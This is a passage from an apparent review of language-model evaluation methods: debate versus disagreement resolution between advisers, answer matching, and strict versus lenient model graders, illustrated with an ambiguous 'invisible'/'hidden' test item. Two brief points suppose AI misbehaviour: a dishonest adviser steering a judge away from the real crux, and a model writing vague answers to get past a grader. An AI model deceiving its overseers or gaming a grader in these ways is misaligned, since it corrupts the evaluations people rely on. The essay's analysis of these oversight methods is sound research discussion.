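The researchers tested this on 620 multiple-choice questions from three difficult benchmarks, using two pairs of advisers and two judges. These were the average results:

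| Procedure | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.6% |
| Debate | 49.2% |
| Two advisers who argue separately | 57.0% |
| Disagreement resolution | 62.1% |
| More accurate adviser alone | 64.6% |

Disagreement resolution beat debate in 10 of the 12 combinations of benchmark, advisers and judge. But the judge contributed very little, because the advisers reached agreement at least 96 percent of the time, and GPT-4o-mini then accepted their answer in 605 of 607 cases. The 62.1 percent therefore mostly measures how often two models persuade each other of the right answer. A judge who knew which adviser was more accurate could have done slightly better by always believing that adviser. When Jiang and colleagues tried stronger judges with one pair of advisers, debate beat disagreement resolution by about three or four points.

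In principle, this procedure suits the ship item well. Two cooperative advisers would quickly agree about the ridge and the patrol, and could tell the judge that the crux is whether "invisible" means out of view from the path or impossible to see from anywhere. In a debate, the side defending "invisible" would benefit from not raising that question.

But the advisers still have to choose one of the two answers. If they settle on "hidden", a judge who accepts the result may never notice that the item was ambiguous. They could also both settle on the wrong answer, "invisible", which Jiang and colleagues call an agreement trap. The researchers did not report how many cruxes concerned the meaning of a word, so it is unclear how often the procedure exposes such disputes.

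They also assume that the advisers generally follow instructions and reason reliably. They write that a fundamentally dishonest model would be a problem for both their procedure and debate. A dishonest adviser could name a harmless factual question as the crux and never mention the ambiguous word. The procedure has no step like cross-examination that would make the adviser commit to one meaning.

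Selecting questions on which two capable models disagree may also increase the share of ambiguous ones. Suppose one question in ten is ambiguous, and the models disagree on half of those and a quarter of the rest. Ambiguous questions would then make up 18 percent of the sample (0.05/0.275). Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that natural disagreements make it harder to guarantee a well-defined correct answer.

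### Does "invisible" match "hidden"?

Removing the answer options would also remove any wording that makes a distractor tempting. In answer matching, one model writes its own answer, and a second model decides whether that answer means the same as a reference answer. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) compares this method with other ways of grading.

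They began with hard mathematics problems whose answers a program could check. They used Scott's pi, a statistic similar to Cohen's kappa, to measure agreement. The model DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.98 when it had the reference answer but 0.72 when it had to judge correctness without one. Scores from a multiple-choice version of the same problems reached 0.26, mostly because the model being tested could pick the right option for problems it couldn't solve on its own.

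The researchers then had people grade answers to questions from MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, two harder benchmarks. Recent models agreed with the human graders about as well as the graders agreed with each other. But this result covers only the questions that both graders considered specific enough to have a single correct answer: 493 from MMLU-Pro and 126 from GPQA-Diamond, less than half of the original data. Many multiple-choice questions are unclear without their options, which show what kind of answer the writer wants.

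The ship item would probably not have passed. Without options, reasonable answers to "Why did the patrol miss the ship?" include "It was behind a ridge" and "They stayed on the path". If a model wrote "It was invisible" and the reference was "It was hidden", the grader would have to decide whether the two mean the same thing in the context of the question. This would be hard because of the same ambiguity that made the distractor tempting, since the two answers nearly match on the loose reading but not on the strict one.

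Free-form answers have the advantage of letting the writer make the intended sense clear, as in "It was invisible from the path because the ridge was in the way". But a model could also write something vague, such as "The patrol couldn't see it", which a grader might accept. Chandak and colleagues did not test whether models could exploit a grader this way.

### Strict and lenient graders

Grading instructions can specify whether synonyms count as correct. *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (2026), a test of the knowledge behind early reading, uses a grading prompt that allows differences in capitalization, hyphens and spacing but not synonyms. A grader that followed it would reject "invisible" unless the list of accepted answers included the word. Many models kept giving the same unlisted synonym, which showed the developers that some lists were missing valid answers. The same check could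 help find ambiguous items, because a wrong answer that many good models write independently is worth reviewing.

Even without such a rule, model graders can be stricter than people. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a model and people both graded GPT-4o's answers to legal questions, and their grades agreed on 88.3 percent of the answers. The model grader rejected 15 percent of the answers that people accepted but accepted only 3 percent of those that people rejected. It sometimes marked an answer wrong for being less specific than the reference, even though the answer was consistent with the facts.

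*LongRecall* (2025) reports a similar pattern. One reference answer about economics mentioned investment and job creation, while a model's answer discussed the loss of market access and economic uncertainty. Human graders accepted the broader answer, but model graders rejected it as not matching the reference's scope. In most of the disagreements, people accepted a match that models rejected. Scope seems to be part of the reason people and models differ here, though deciding whether an answer covers a reference is a different task from choosing between two options.

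Models aren't always the stricter graders. *BLUEX v2* (2026) uses open-ended questions from Brazilian university entrance exams and gives the grader a list of criteria for each answer. In a check of 200 judgments, the model's most common error was to accept something that people rejected. The model's kappa was 0.69 with one human reviewer and 0.64 with the other, compared with 0.82 between the reviewers. Different tasks and instructions could explain why this grader was lenient and the others strict, so these results don't show that models in general are strict or lenient.

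The reference answer can affect the score as much as the grader does. According to *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026), graders that rely only on references give low scores to correct answers that the references leave out, while graders without references tend to accept wrong answers.

Better definitions can remove ambiguity but still leave vagueness. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) distinguishes the two, describing a vague term as one with a clear meaning but fuzzy boundaries. A grading instruction could remove the ambiguity in "invisible" by defining it as "out of view from the path", but it would still be unclear how well concealed a ship must be to count as "hidden".

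Sometimes people disagree with each other more than with the model. In *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?* (2026), two people checked 400 short answers that Gemini 2.5 Flash had graded. Agreement was very high overall, with a kappa of at least 0.93 for every pair of graders. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, the two people's kappa was 0.85, while the model's kappa with one of them was 0.97. Of the 80 HotpotQA answers, the two people disagreed on about six, and the model disagreed with that person on about one.

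The researchers attribute the disagreements to ambiguous reference answers rather than grading errors. That is plausible, but the figures show only that the model and one person interpreted the references in much the same way. The other person's interpretation may have been just as reasonable.

*Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (2026) provides the clearest case of a grader accepting a different reading of a question. A manual check of 30 verdicts by the grader, Gemini 2.5 Flash, found one error. The question was "The cat in the hat boy and girl?", and the reference answer was based on reading it as asking who played the girl in the 2003 film. The model being tested took the question to be about the characters and answered that they had no names. The grader ignored the reference and marked this correct. The paper counts the verdict as an error but considers the model's interpretation much more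 obvious than the one behind the reference.
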